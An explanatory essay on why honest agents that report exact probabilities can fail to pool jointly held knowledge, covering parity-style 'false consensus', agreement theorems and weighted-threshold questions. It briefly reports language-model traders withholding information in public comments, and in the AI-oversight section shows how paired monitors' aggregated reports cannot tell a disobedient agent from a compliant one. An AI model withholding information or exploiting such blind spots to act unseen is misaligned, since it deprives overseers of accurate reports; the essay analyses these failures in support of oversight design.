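# When honest agents fail to pool knowledge because of how the answer depends on it

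## How can honest agents miss an answer they jointly know?

Information aggregation is the process of combining what a group's members separately know into a single conclusion. Economists study it in markets, psychologists in committees and, more recently, computer scientists in groups of AI models. A common method is to ask each member for a probability and combine the numbers. This works well for many questions, but for some the reports reveal nothing about the answer, even though the members together have enough evidence to determine it and each one calculates correctly and reports truthfully. This failure happens because of how the answer depends on the separate pieces of evidence.

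### Connectors and coins

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a small example from order fulfilment. A customer orders a part that comes with one of two connector types. One AI agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The two types are equally likely in both the order and the delivery, and knowing the order doesn't help predict the delivery. Someone asks each agent how likely it is that the order and delivery match.

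The first agent reasons that, whichever type the customer ordered, the warehouse had an even chance of sending it, and answers 50%. The second agent reasons that, whichever type the warehouse sent, the customer had an even chance of having ordered it, and also answers 50%. Both answers are correct given what each agent knows, but the person who asked has learned nothing. If either agent had told the other which connector type it knew about, the other could have answered the question with certainty.

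*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2023) presents the same problem with coins, which makes it easier to inspect. Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the results differ. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the answer is the parity, or XOR, of the two bits. XOR is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, which for two bits means when they differ. (Asking whether the connectors match is the same question with yes and no swapped.) The four possible cases each have probability 1/4.

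| Alice's coin | Bob's coin | Do they differ? | Alice's belief that they differ | Bob's belief that they differ | Belief of someone who sees both coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If Alice has a 0, she cannot tell the first row from the second, and the answer is no in one and yes in the other. If she has a 1, she cannot tell the third from the fourth, and again the answers differ. Bob has the same problem. Hearing the other's number does not help either of them, because each would hear 1/2 in every row, which rules out none of them.

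Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005) model the case as a simple market in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*. Two traders each hold one of the bits and trade a security that pays $1 if the bits differ. Each bids the security's expected value, and the average bid becomes the public price. The price opens at 50 cents. Neither trader learns anything from it, so neither changes its bid and the price stays there.

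Alice and Bob do have something to tell each other. Suppose Alice has a 0 and Bob a 1. Alice puts half her probability on the first row and half on the second, while Bob splits his between the second and the fourth. The only row that both consider possible is the true one. But if each reports only the probability that their bits differ, both say one half, and their reports don't show that they consider different rows possible.

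The agents can find the answer with the same coins if the question is different. Feigenbaum and colleagues also consider a security that pays if at least one coin is a 1. An agent holding a 1 is certain the security pays and reports 1, while an agent holding a 0 reports 1/2. Anyone who sees the two reports can work out both coins.

The failure can also occur with more than two agents and with beliefs other than one half. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) has an example with any number of agents, each holding a fair random bit, where the question is whether the sum of the bits is odd. Each agent assigns probability 1/2 to an odd sum, whatever its own bit. Even an agent who knew 99 of 100 bits would still assign 1/2, because the answer would depend on the last bit. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* uses dice instead of coins. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private,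 and both put the chance that they rolled the same number at 1/6, before and after they compare beliefs.

The shared belief can also be confident. In an example from *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011), each of two firms is either profitable or losing money and knows only its own result. The question is whether both are in the same situation. If "both profitable" and "both losing" have probability 0.4 each, and the two mixed cases 0.1 each, a profitable firm puts the chance of a match at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, and so does a losing one. Both firms therefore report 80% even when their situations differ, which happens one time in five.

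### What "honest" means here

We need a few terms to state the failure exactly. A *private signal* is evidence that only one agent sees, such as Alice's coin. The *target* is the quantity or yes-or-no answer that someone wants from the group. The *common prior* is the set of probabilities that all agents share before anyone sees a private signal; for the coins, it is 1/4 for each row of the table. A *belief report* is an agent's truthful statement of its current probability, or expected value, for the target. The *pooled answer* is what someone who saw every private signal would conclude.

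In symbols, let X₁, …, Xₙ be the private signals and Y a yes-or-no target, with 1 for yes. The common prior is a joint distribution over all of these. Agent i's first belief report is

pᵢ = Pr(Y = 1 | Xᵢ),

and the pooled answer is

Pr(Y = 1 | X₁, …, Xₙ).

If the agents go on to a second round, each also conditions on the reports it has heard. For the coins, p₁ and p₂ are always 1/2 while the pooled answer is always 0 or 1. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a *false consensus*: all agents report the same belief, none will change it, and it differs from the pooled answer. (A famous theorem in Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, implies that such agents cannot stay knowingly at odds, but it does not promise that what they agree on is the pooled answer.)

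An honest agent, in this setting, reports its exact conditional expectation of the target, given everything it has seen and heard, and hides nothing that anyone asked it for. Real agents, human or artificial, sometimes misreport for advantage or make arithmetic mistakes. Feigenbaum and colleagues assume that traders bid truthfully and treat each round as the last, but they don't claim this would be the best strategy for a trader who thought ahead. Assuming ideal agents isolates the cause of failure, and Chu and Shen use exact reports for the same reason. If every report is exact, any information that is lost must be lost because of what the reports contain.

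The last part of the definition matters too. Alice would gladly reveal her coin. Nobody asked her to.

### Four failures that look the same from outside

When a group has the evidence but gets the answer wrong, more familiar explanations are worth checking first, and they require different remedies.

Agents may miss the answer because they are lying. For example, the agent with the delivery record might say that type A arrived when it saw type B. There is some evidence that AI agents are not fully candid about what they know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave language models private signals, had them trade in prediction markets and, in some of the markets, let them post public comments. The models tended to withhold information, posting comments that were much shorter than their private justifications and different in content. Incentives for candour might reduce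 this withholding, but they would not help Alice and Bob, who are already candid.

A group can also miss the answer because a member doesn't share evidence. In one task from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), a team must choose where to evacuate, and the member who knows that a dam upstream is about to release water may never bring it up. The facts that everybody has point to a wrong option, and the members do not know that their information differs. Across 65 tasks of this kind and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. This failure is the most similar to the coin problem, since Alice's coin also goes unmentioned. But the team member could have mentioned the dam, because the team talks in ordinary sentences, while Alice can send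 only one number and has already sent the correct one.

A third possibility is that the judges share an error, as when every model on a panel mistakes length for quality and prefers the longer of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), then gives about 3.5. Three frontier models from different providers were more accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items. These judges misread the same material in the same way, so adding a judge with different blind spots would help. It would not help Alice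 and Bob, because they misread nothing and their coins are already independent. Another observer of Alice's coin would also report 1/2, however different their training.

Finally, the agents may fail to infer the answer even when their reports contain it. Galanis's hardest market is a good example because it closely resembles the coin problem. There are three facts, a, b and c, each equally likely to be yes or no. Trader 1 sees b and c, trader 2 sees a and c, and trader 3 sees a and b. The security pays only if exactly two facts are yes. In this case all three are yes, so the security is worthless.

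Suppose each trader in turn moves the price to its own honest belief. Trader 1 sees that b and c are yes but cannot tell whether a is too, so it moves the price to 0.5. The others can infer from this price that b and c are not both no, because trader 1 would then have known that the security could not pay and would have priced it at 0. Trader 2 sees that a and c are yes and leaves the price at 0.5. If c had been no, trader 2 would have inferred from the first price that b was yes. It would then have known the answer, whether a was yes or no, and moved the price to 0 or 1. Trader 3 can therefore infer that c is yes. It already sees that a and b are yes, so it moves the price to 0, which is correct.

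Ideal traders reach the right price in this set-up in three steps, but the median market in the experiment ended at 0.5. More capable models, which Galanis tested three months later, did no better overall. They were less often confidently wrong, but hedged near 0.5 instead. In the coin problem the price is also 0.5, but better reasoning would not help there because traders have nothing more to infer.

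We can tell the cases apart by asking what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the messages alone. Chu and Shen build their experiments around this idea, asking whether the format of a message can carry what the decision needs, whether the sender picks the relevant evidence, and whether the recipient uses it correctly. To separate the three, they compare the group's forecast with the exact Bayesian answer and with the same model's forecast when it has all the evidence. When agents send facts in these experiments, a relay copies the values, so a sender can choose what to pass on but cannot falsify it. The coin problem is a failure of format, because even a perfect reasoner who had both reports would still put the probability at 1/2.

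### Why this comes up in AI oversight

AI developers increasingly use other AI systems to check their own, and they often want more than one opinion. They usually combine the resulting verdicts or probabilities in one of three ways.

One way to combine agents' answers is a vote or some other fixed formula. *RoPoLL* (2026) defines a jury of language models as a set of judges that share a rubric but run on different models, plus a function that merges their scores. According to Hossain and colleagues, developers often keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it, so the merged verdict shapes the next model.

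Another is a market price. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes that models trade on whether a claim is true, with an automated market maker setting the price. It treats the price at which trading settles as the group's credence.

The third is a judge who hears the arguments, as in AI debate, where two systems argue over a claim that a human judge could not fully check unaided. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater splits the claim into sub-claims, and an agreed rule combines the answers to these into an answer to the original claim. Here too, the outcome depends on how the original claim depends on its parts. For example, the rule might count a statistical assumption as justified if most of the published papers in the area support it.

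The coin problem can arise when agents see different things, as they usually do in multi-agent systems. An ordinary jury is not exposed to it, because every judge reads the same response and none holds a private signal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that sub-agents have their own prompts, tools and reasoning, which the agent in charge does not automatically see. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy such systems, the deliberation behind a decision can be scattered over so many contexts that no single log contains all of it.

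Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an AI agent did what its user told it to do. One monitor has the user's instructions and another has the record of the agent's actions. This question has the same structure as the connector question. Say the agent follows instructions 95% of the time, all instructions are equally common, and when the agent disobeys, it is equally likely to carry out any of the other instructions. Then each monitor will report a 95% chance that the agent complied, whatever the instructions were and whatever the agent did. Both will report this even when the agent disobeyed, so an average, a vote or a market price based on their reports will be the same as when it complied.

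## Does it help to keep talking until everyone agrees?

If two monitors both report 95%, their overseer could show each monitor the other's number and ask again, repeating this until the numbers stop changing. This helps for many questions, because an agent's reported belief is also evidence about what that agent has seen.

### What an announcement rules out

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one fair bit, both bits happen to be 1, and each must estimate the probability that both are 1. Alice sees her own 1, thinks Bob's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and reports 1/2. Bob does the same. If Bob had held a 0, he would have reported 0, so Alice can infer from his 1/2 that he holds a 1. Bob infers the same about her. In the second round both report 1, the answer they would have reached by pooling their bits.

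Now leave the bits as they are and ask whether they differ, which is the two-coin problem again.

| Both bits are 1 | Target: are both 1? | Target: do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| What an agent with a 0 would have reported | 0 | 1/2 |
| What each agent can rule out | that the other holds a 0 | nothing |
| Second reports | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Pooled answer | 1 | 0 |

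The first reports are the same for both questions, but they are informative only for the first question, because a different bit would have changed the reported number only there.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, write the general rule as follows. Let Q(ω) be the set of cases that Bob considers possible when the true case is ω, and let p(ω) be the belief that Alice would report in that case. After she reports, Bob's set shrinks to

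Q′(ω) = Q(ω) ∩ {ω′ : p(ω′) = p(ω)}.

When one agent makes a report, the listener rules out every case in which she would have said something else. To do this, he has to know what she would have reported in each case, and therefore which cases she can tell apart. The agreement theorems assume that he knows this.

### Why the numbers must meet

Aumann proved the first of these theorems in 1976. He showed that if two people have a common prior, and their beliefs about an event are *common knowledge*, then those beliefs are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

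The proof is short, and it also identifies the number that they share. Let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge, meaning the set of cases that remain open given only what is common knowledge between them. P divides up exactly into groups of cases that Alice cannot tell apart. Her belief is common knowledge, so it is the same number, q₁, in every group. The probability of the target across all of P must then be q₁ as well. The same argument applied to Bob's groups gives q₂, so

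q₁ = Pr(Y = 1 | P) = q₂.

The agreed belief is therefore what an outsider would conclude from the common knowledge alone, which is the average of the pooled answers across the cases still in P. When the target is "are both 1?", the first reports shrink P to a single case, so the average is the answer. In the parity problem, P still contains all four cases, with pooled answers 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 1/2.

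Two people can know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely cases, a, b, c and d, and a target that is yes in a and d. Alice knows only whether the case is in the pair a and b or the pair c and d. Bob knows only whether it is d. If the true case is a, Alice's belief that the target is yes is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's belief. But Bob cannot rule out c. If the case were c, Alice could not rule out d, where Bob's belief would be 1, so Bob doesn't know whether Alice knows his belief.

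Alice and Bob close this gap by saying their numbers aloud. When Bob says 1/3, Alice can rule out d. If the true case were c, she would now know it and report 0. Instead she repeats 1/2. Bob couldn't rule out c the first time she said 1/2, but now he can, so he moves to 1/2 himself.

Aumann remarked that people who exchange beliefs in this way will continue until the beliefs are equal. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis proved that two agents with a common prior, each able to distinguish only finitely many situations, reach a shared belief after finitely many exchanges. For any number n, there is an example in which the two agents repeat the same conflicting beliefs for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also pointed out that the shared belief may differ from the one the agents would have reached by exchanging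 their evidence directly, but described such examples as rare.

Agents can also all give the same number for several rounds and then change their answers together. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis build an example in stages. The table below shows an intermediate stage, with the weights scaled up to give 80 equally likely cases. Alice learns the row and Bob learns the column.

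| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | none | 24 no |
| Row 2 | none | 3 yes | 9 no |
| Row 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | none |

Suppose the true case is in the top left cell. Alice reports 9/36, or 1/4. Bob learns nothing from this, because every row gives 1/4. His column also gives 9/36, so he reports 1/4 too. He would have reported 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3, so Alice now knows that he is in column 1. That leaves her with nine yes cases and three no cases, so she changes her report to 3/4. Bob can then rule out row 3, where she would have changed it to 0, and he also reports 3/4, which is the pooled answer. With two more rows and two more columns, the agents report 1/4 four times in a row before their reports change.

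An overseer who stops at the first round in which everyone gives the same number may stop too early. The overseer also can't tell from the numbers alone whether more talk would help. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of beliefs could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational agents. The one restriction is that when an agent reports exactly 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. Such a report also settles the question, since no further evidence can move an ideal agent that is certain, so a false consensus always lies strictly between 0 and 1.

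### When the agents see only an average

In many groups, members see only a summary of one another's beliefs, such as a market price or a mean score. McKelvey and Page (1986), in *Common Knowledge, Consensus, and Aggregate Information*, extended Aumann's theorem to this situation. As Bergin (1998) states their result in *Common Knowledge With Monotone Statistics*, common knowledge of a single summary of everyone's beliefs makes all the beliefs equal if the summary is a sum of one term per agent and each term strictly increases with that agent's belief, as in an average.

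This is surprising at first, because an average can stay fixed while one belief rises and another falls. A short calculation shows why that cannot happen once the average is common knowledge. Let P again be the common-knowledge event, let qᵢ be agent i's belief, and let r be the probability of yes across P. Each agent's belief averages out to r over P, so the published average must be r too. And since qᵢ is the correct probability of yes given agent i's evidence,

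E[qᵢY | P] = E[qᵢ² | P].

Summing this over all n agents gives nr² on the left side, because the beliefs always sum to nr. The squared beliefs on the right therefore average r², which is possible only if every belief equals r in every case. The argument does not work for every summary that rises with each belief. Bergin reports that McKelvey and Page themselves gave a counterexample for summaries that are not sums of this kind.

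*Common Knowledge of an Aggregate of Expectations* (Nielsen, Brandenburger, Geanakoplos, McKelvey and Page, 1990) simplifies the proof and extends the result from probabilities of an event to expected values of any numerical quantity. *Common Knowledge of a Multivariate Aggregate Statistic* (1995) extends it to several quantities at once and to summaries that people observe with some error.

In all these versions, the conclusion is that the beliefs are equal. The two traders whose price stays at 50 cents satisfy it, since both bid 50 cents and everyone knows it. In some set-ups, people can also pool their information. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, describe an experiment in which people act on private information, see a public summary of everyone's actions, and then update and act again. In their model of that task, ideal reasoners eventually pool all their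 information. That result depends on the task, since the 1986 theorem guarantees only a shared belief.

### How long agreement takes

Even if agreement takes only a finite number of exchanges, that number could be far too large for people to complete. Aaronson originally suspected that this was why honest people fail to agree in practice, but found in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that it was not.

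His definition of agreement allows for small gaps and rare failures. The target is a quantity between 0 and 1. Two agents (ε, δ)-agree if the probability that their expected values differ by more than ε is at most δ:

Pr[|E_A − E_B| > ε] ≤ δ.

Aaronson proved that two agents who take turns announcing their expected values need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring those values within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. In his example, two people estimate the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. However much each of them knows, they need at most 64 messages to bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4.

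The proof tracks the average of the squared expectation over the common prior. When Alice announces a and Bob updates to b, this average rises by E[(b − a)²]. As long as a and b differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

Agents don't need to send their exact expectations, which may have infinitely many digits. Each agent can compare its expectation with that of an imaginary onlooker who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private signal. It then sends only "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant. For N agents who can talk only along certain links, it is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message must cross between any two agents.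 *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives related bounds for agents who reveal only which action they favour.

δ is a probability over the common prior, so the agents may still be far apart in some unlikely cases. Aaronson conjectures that for some targets, guaranteeing a small gap in *every* case would take a number of bits proportional to the amount of private information. The prior itself could also be wrong. If the agents share a prior that does not match reality, they can expect to agree and in fact fail to.

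Agents can agree after little communication partly because agreement doesn't require them to be right. Aaronson writes that whether the agents' expectations match external reality is "irrelevant" to his measure. He considers a case where each agent holds n bits and the target is a randomly chosen function of all of them. To estimate its value to within 1/10 with high probability, the agents must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, but to agree using the two-bit messages, they need a number that depends only on ε and δ. When n is large enough, they will agree long before they could have worked out the answer. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, make the same criticism using the parity problem, and look for extra conditions under which agreement would be accurate.

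The parity problem also shows the limit of Aaronson's proof. Alice and Bob's average squared belief starts at 1/4, whereas it would be 1/2 for someone who saw both coins. It has room to rise, but only disagreement raises it, and they agree from the start.

### Agreement as a model of alignment

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to estimate how hard it is to align AI systems with people. Its model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has a function that scores every possible situation from 0 to 1, for example on harmlessness or honesty. The agents exchange numbers, which in current training methods would correspond to ratings, safety flags or preferences between two responses. They succeed if, on each task, every two agents' expected scores are within that task's ε of each other with probability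 greater than 1 − δ.

Nayebi does not assume a common prior. The agents first exchange messages until they can construct one, and then run a version of Aaronson's procedure. The total is at most of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible situations in the largest task. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior, and it can be enormous, because the number of situations often grows exponentially with the length of a task's description. In the other direction, Nayebi proves that for some scoring functions and priors, no method can use fewer than order MN² log(1/ε) bits. The practical advice is to align AI systems on a small set of widely shared values, since the cost rises with every objective added.

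These figures assume unlimited computing power. When agents must estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi's upper bound is about 10 to the power 10¹³ elementary operations, even for two agents with one task, a common prior and very loose tolerances. This bound is for one procedure, and a better one might need far fewer operations. But Nayebi shows that any procedure of the same sampling type can require exponentially many samples when a rare situation matters.

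This effort limits the gap between the agents' expected scores, but Nayebi's criterion does not involve the pooled answer. Suppose a user wants one of two equally likely things and an AI agent, not knowing which, does one of them out of the user's sight. If the score is 1 when the agent does what the user wants and 0 otherwise, this is the connector problem again, and both expect a score of 1/2. They meet the criterion for any ε and δ before exchanging any messages, although the agent has done the wrong thing half the time.

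Nayebi's lower bounds on communication still apply to a group that wants the pooled answer. Agents with a common prior who are both close to the pooled answer must also be close to each other, so reaching it takes at least as much communication as agreeing. The upper bounds do not carry over, because the procedures behind them may stop at a false consensus.

The choice of objectives can change the outcome. Suppose the user and the agent must also agree on which of the two things the user wanted. The user is already certain of this, so if ε and δ are small enough, they can agree only if the agent learns it. The agent then knows whether it did the right thing. But this adds one to M, the number of objectives, which Nayebi advises keeping small.

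## Which yes-or-no questions do honest reports always settle?

The agreement theorems guarantee that agents who keep exchanging beliefs will end up sharing one, but not that it will be right. Feigenbaum and colleagues identified the yes-or-no questions for which it always is, in the case where each agent holds one bit. If the answer is yes exactly when a weighted sum of the bits reaches a fixed level, honest agents who are repeatedly told the average of their beliefs always arrive at the pooled answer. For every other question, some common prior leads them to a false consensus.

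### One bit each and a public price

Their model extends the two-trader market to n agents. Agent i sees one bit, xᵢ, and the agents share a prior over the 2ⁿ combinations of bits. Together, the bits determine the answer, f(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. As before, the security pays $1 if the answer is yes, and after each round the agents see only the average bid, which is the price.

Agents can sometimes work out the answer from their average bid alone. When two agents each hold a fair bit and want to know whether at least one bit is a 1, the first price, which is their average bid, is 0.5 if neither bit is a 1, 0.75 if exactly one is, and 1 if both are. Both agents therefore bid the right answer in the second round.

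After each round, every agent rules out the combinations of bits that would have produced a different price. An outsider who knew the prior but saw only the prices could do the same. There are only finitely many combinations, so the price eventually stops changing. By McKelvey and Page's theorem, all the bids are then equal. A final price of 0 or 1 is always right, so the agents can fail to settle the question only if the final price is somewhere in between.

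### What counts as a weighted threshold

A weighted threshold function gives yes exactly when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

for some fixed weights w₁, …, wₙ and some fixed level θ. "Are all the bits 1?" fits this form, with every weight equal to 1 and θ equal to n. A committee whose chair has two votes fits it too, with a weight of 2 for the chair. Weights can also be negative: "is the first bit 1 and the second 0?" is the same as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.

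*Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) uses this definition. Feigenbaum and colleagues fix θ at 1, which would exclude questions like "are all the bits 0?", but their proof works for any value of θ.

They prove that the price reaches f(x) under every common prior if and only if f is a weighted threshold function. The only requirement on the prior is that it gives the true combination of bits a probability above zero, so the bits can depend on one another in complicated ways.

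### Why threshold questions cannot get stuck

For example, suppose three agents each hold a bit, the question is whether most of the bits are 1s, and the price has stopped at 0.7. Every agent then believes the probability of a yes is 70%, and so does an outsider who has seen only the prices. Agent 1 knows its own bit and the outsider doesn't, yet they agree, so knowing that bit makes no difference to the probability. Agent 1 must therefore be just as likely to hold a 1 when the answer is yes as when it is no. The same is true of agents 2 and 3.

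If the price stopped at 0.7, the expected number of 1s across the three agents would have to be the same whether the answer is yes or no. But there are at least two 1s when the answer is yes and at most one when it is no, so the price cannot stop at 0.7 or anywhere else strictly between 0 and 1.

The general proof replaces the number of 1s with the weighted sum. Let S be the set of combinations that remain when the price stops changing, and let p be the final price. Suppose that p is strictly between 0 and 1, and write

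aᵢ = Pr(xᵢ = 1 | S, yes) and bᵢ = Pr(xᵢ = 1 | S, no).

If agent i holds a 1, Bayes' rule gives its belief on the left below, and this belief must equal the price:

p·aᵢ / (p·aᵢ + (1 − p)·bᵢ) = p.

This simplifies to aᵢ = bᵢ. If the agent holds a 0, the same calculation with 1 − aᵢ and 1 − bᵢ leads to the same result. Multiplying by the weights and adding over all agents gives

w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ = w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ.

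The left side is the expected weighted sum when the answer is yes, so it is at least θ. The right side is the expected weighted sum when the answer is no, so it is below θ. The two sides cannot be equal, so p must be 0 or 1.

### How to trap agents on any other question

Proving the other half of the theorem requires a bad prior for every question that is not a weighted threshold. Feigenbaum and colleagues find one using geometry. They treat each combination of bits as a point, so two bits give the corners of a square and three bits give the corners of a cube. A question is a weighted threshold exactly when a flat cut (a line through the square or a plane through the cube) can separate the yes points from the no points.

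The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. If the hull of the yes points and the hull of the no points don't meet, a flat cut separates them, so the question is a threshold. If a question is not a threshold, then, the two hulls share at least one point, x\*.

We can then write x\* both as a weighted average of yes points z¹, z², …, with weights λ₁, λ₂, …, and as a weighted average of no points y¹, y², …, with weights μ₁, μ₂, …. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The bad prior gives probability λₖ/2 to each yes point zᵏ and μⱼ/2 to each no point yʲ.

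Under this prior, yes and no are equally likely. The probability that agent i holds a 1 is the i-th coordinate of x\* whether the answer is yes or no, because the yes points and the no points both average to x\*. Agent i's bit is therefore no evidence about the answer, and the agent bids 1/2 whatever it holds. Every agent does the same, so the price is 1/2 for every combination of bits that can occur, and nobody learns anything from it.

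For the two-coin problem, the yes points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are opposite corners of the square, and so are the no points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two diagonals cross at their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), so all four weights are 1/2 and the construction gives each combination a probability of 1/4, which is the prior for two fair coins.

The agents can also get stuck at probabilities other than one half. If the yes points share a total probability of p and the no points share 1 − p, everyone bids p. In Lehrer and Samet's two-firm example, the two matching cases share 0.8 and the two mixed cases share 0.2, so both firms report 80%.

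### Exactly two of three

"Are exactly two of the three bits 1?" is a less obvious case. The yes points are 110, 101 and 011, and their average is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The no points include 000 and 111, and the point two thirds of the way from 000 to 111 is also (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), so the convex hulls of the yes points and the no points meet there.

Each point's probability is half its weight. The yes points each have weight 1/3 and probability 1/6. On the no side, 111 has weight 2/3 and probability 1/3, and 000 has weight 1/3 and probability 1/6. The table compares this prior with the uniform one, under which the three bits are independent fair coin flips.

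| Bits | Exactly two 1s? | Probability, bad prior | First price, bad prior | Probability, uniform prior | First price, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 100, 010, 001 | no | 0 | cannot occur | 1/8 each | 1/3 |
| 110, 101, 011 | yes | 1/6 each | 1/2 | 1/8 each | 5/12 |
| 111 | no | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Under the bad prior, an agent that holds a 1 knows the combination is either one of two yes combinations, with a total probability of 1/3, or 111, also with probability 1/3, so it bids 1/2. An agent that holds a 0 knows the combination is either one yes combination or 000, each with probability 1/6, so it also bids 1/2. The price is therefore always 1/2, and the agents never learn whether exactly two of them hold a 1.

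Under the uniform prior, an agent who holds a 1 needs exactly one of the other two to hold a 1, which has a probability of 1/2. An agent who holds a 0 needs both of the others to hold a 1, which has a probability of 1/4. With k 1s among the three agents, the first price is therefore

1/4 + k/12,

which is different for each k. Everyone can work out k from the price, and in the second round all three bid the right answer. When all three hold a 1, the first price is 1/2, the same as under the bad prior. But under the uniform prior only 111 produces that price, so the agents can infer that the answer is no.

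Ueda (2020), in *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market*, generalises this calculation. Suppose the answer depends only on the number of 1s, and the prior treats all agents alike. The agents then settle the question in the second round, unless an agent with a 1 and an agent with a 0 would make the same first bid, in which case nobody learns anything from the bids. This can happen even with fair bits, for example when the question is whether exactly two of four are 1. An agent with a 1 needs exactly one more 1 among the other three bits, and an agent with a 0 needs exactly two. Both have a probability of 3/8, so the price stays at 3/8.

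A question can also have more than one bad prior. Take the question of whether exactly two of three bits are 1, and suppose everyone knows that agent 1 holds a 1 and that the other two bits are fair coin flips. The answer is then yes if the two flips differ and no if they match, so agents 2 and 3 face the two-coin problem.

The theorem guarantees at least one bad prior for every question that isn't a threshold, but it doesn't establish how often such priors arise in practice. Ueda shows, for example, that agents can answer even the parity question if their bits are independent and all have the same bias towards 0 or 1.

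### Sorting familiar questions

A question is a threshold if some weights and a level θ work. One quick way to show that a question is not a threshold, which Anthony uses in a proof about a family of yes-or-no functions, is to find two yes combinations and two no combinations that have the same sum, bit by bit. The two pairs then have the same total weighted sum, whatever the weights. But a threshold would require the yes pair's total to be at least 2θ and the no pair's total to be below 2θ, so the totals could not be equal.

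Suppose the question is whether exactly two of three bits are 1. The combinations 110 and 101 make the answer yes, and adding them position by position gives (2, 1, 1). The combinations 111 and 100 make the answer no, and they have the same sum. Giving each of these four combinations a probability of 1/4 produces a bad prior, because every agent then assigns yes a probability of 1/2, whichever bit that agent sees.

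| Question | Threshold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are all n bits 1? | yes | x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ n |
| Is any bit 1? | yes | x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 1 |
| Are at least k bits 1? (Majority is one case.) | yes | x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ k |
| Does the chair hold a 1, along with at least one of two others? | yes | 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | no | for two bits, 01 + 10 = 00 + 11 |
| Do all the bits match? | no | for three bits, 000 + 111 = 100 + 011 |
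| Are exactly k bits 1, with k between 1 and n − 1? | no | for two of three, 110 + 101 = 111 + 100 |
| Is either of two pairs complete? | no | 1100 + 0011 = 1010 + 0101 |

Showing that a question is not a threshold sometimes takes more than two combinations on each side. Anthony cites a theorem of Elgot that a question is not a threshold exactly when some list of yes combinations has the same sum as an equally long list of no combinations, with repeats allowed. For the question "exactly two of three", the yes list 110, 101, 011 and the no list 111, 111, 000 both add up to (2, 2, 2). Giving each of the six entries a probability of 1/6 produces the bad prior in the earlier table, where 111 has a probability of 1/3 because it appears twice.

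The last question in the table asks whether either of two pairs is complete. An extra 1 can never turn a yes into a no, as it can with parity, but the agents can still get stuck. Suppose an intruder can get into a system with the password and the security key for either of two accounts. Each of four administrators knows whether the intruder has a different one of these four items. Four situations are equally likely: the intruder has both items for the first account, both for the second, both passwords, or both keys. The intruder can get in only in the first two. An administrator who knows that the intruder has the first password can't tell whether the intruder also has the matching key or the other password, and so reports a 1/2 chance that the intruder can get in. The other three administrators also report 1/2, whether or not the intruder has the item they know about.

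It isn't always easy to tell from a question's wording whether it is a threshold. For example, Anthony analyses a rule for six bits that gives yes in any of these cases:

- bit 2 or bit 3 is 1, and so is bit 1 or bit 6
- bits 2 and 3 are both 1, and so is bit 4 or bit 5
- bit 1 is 1, and so is bit 5 or bit 6

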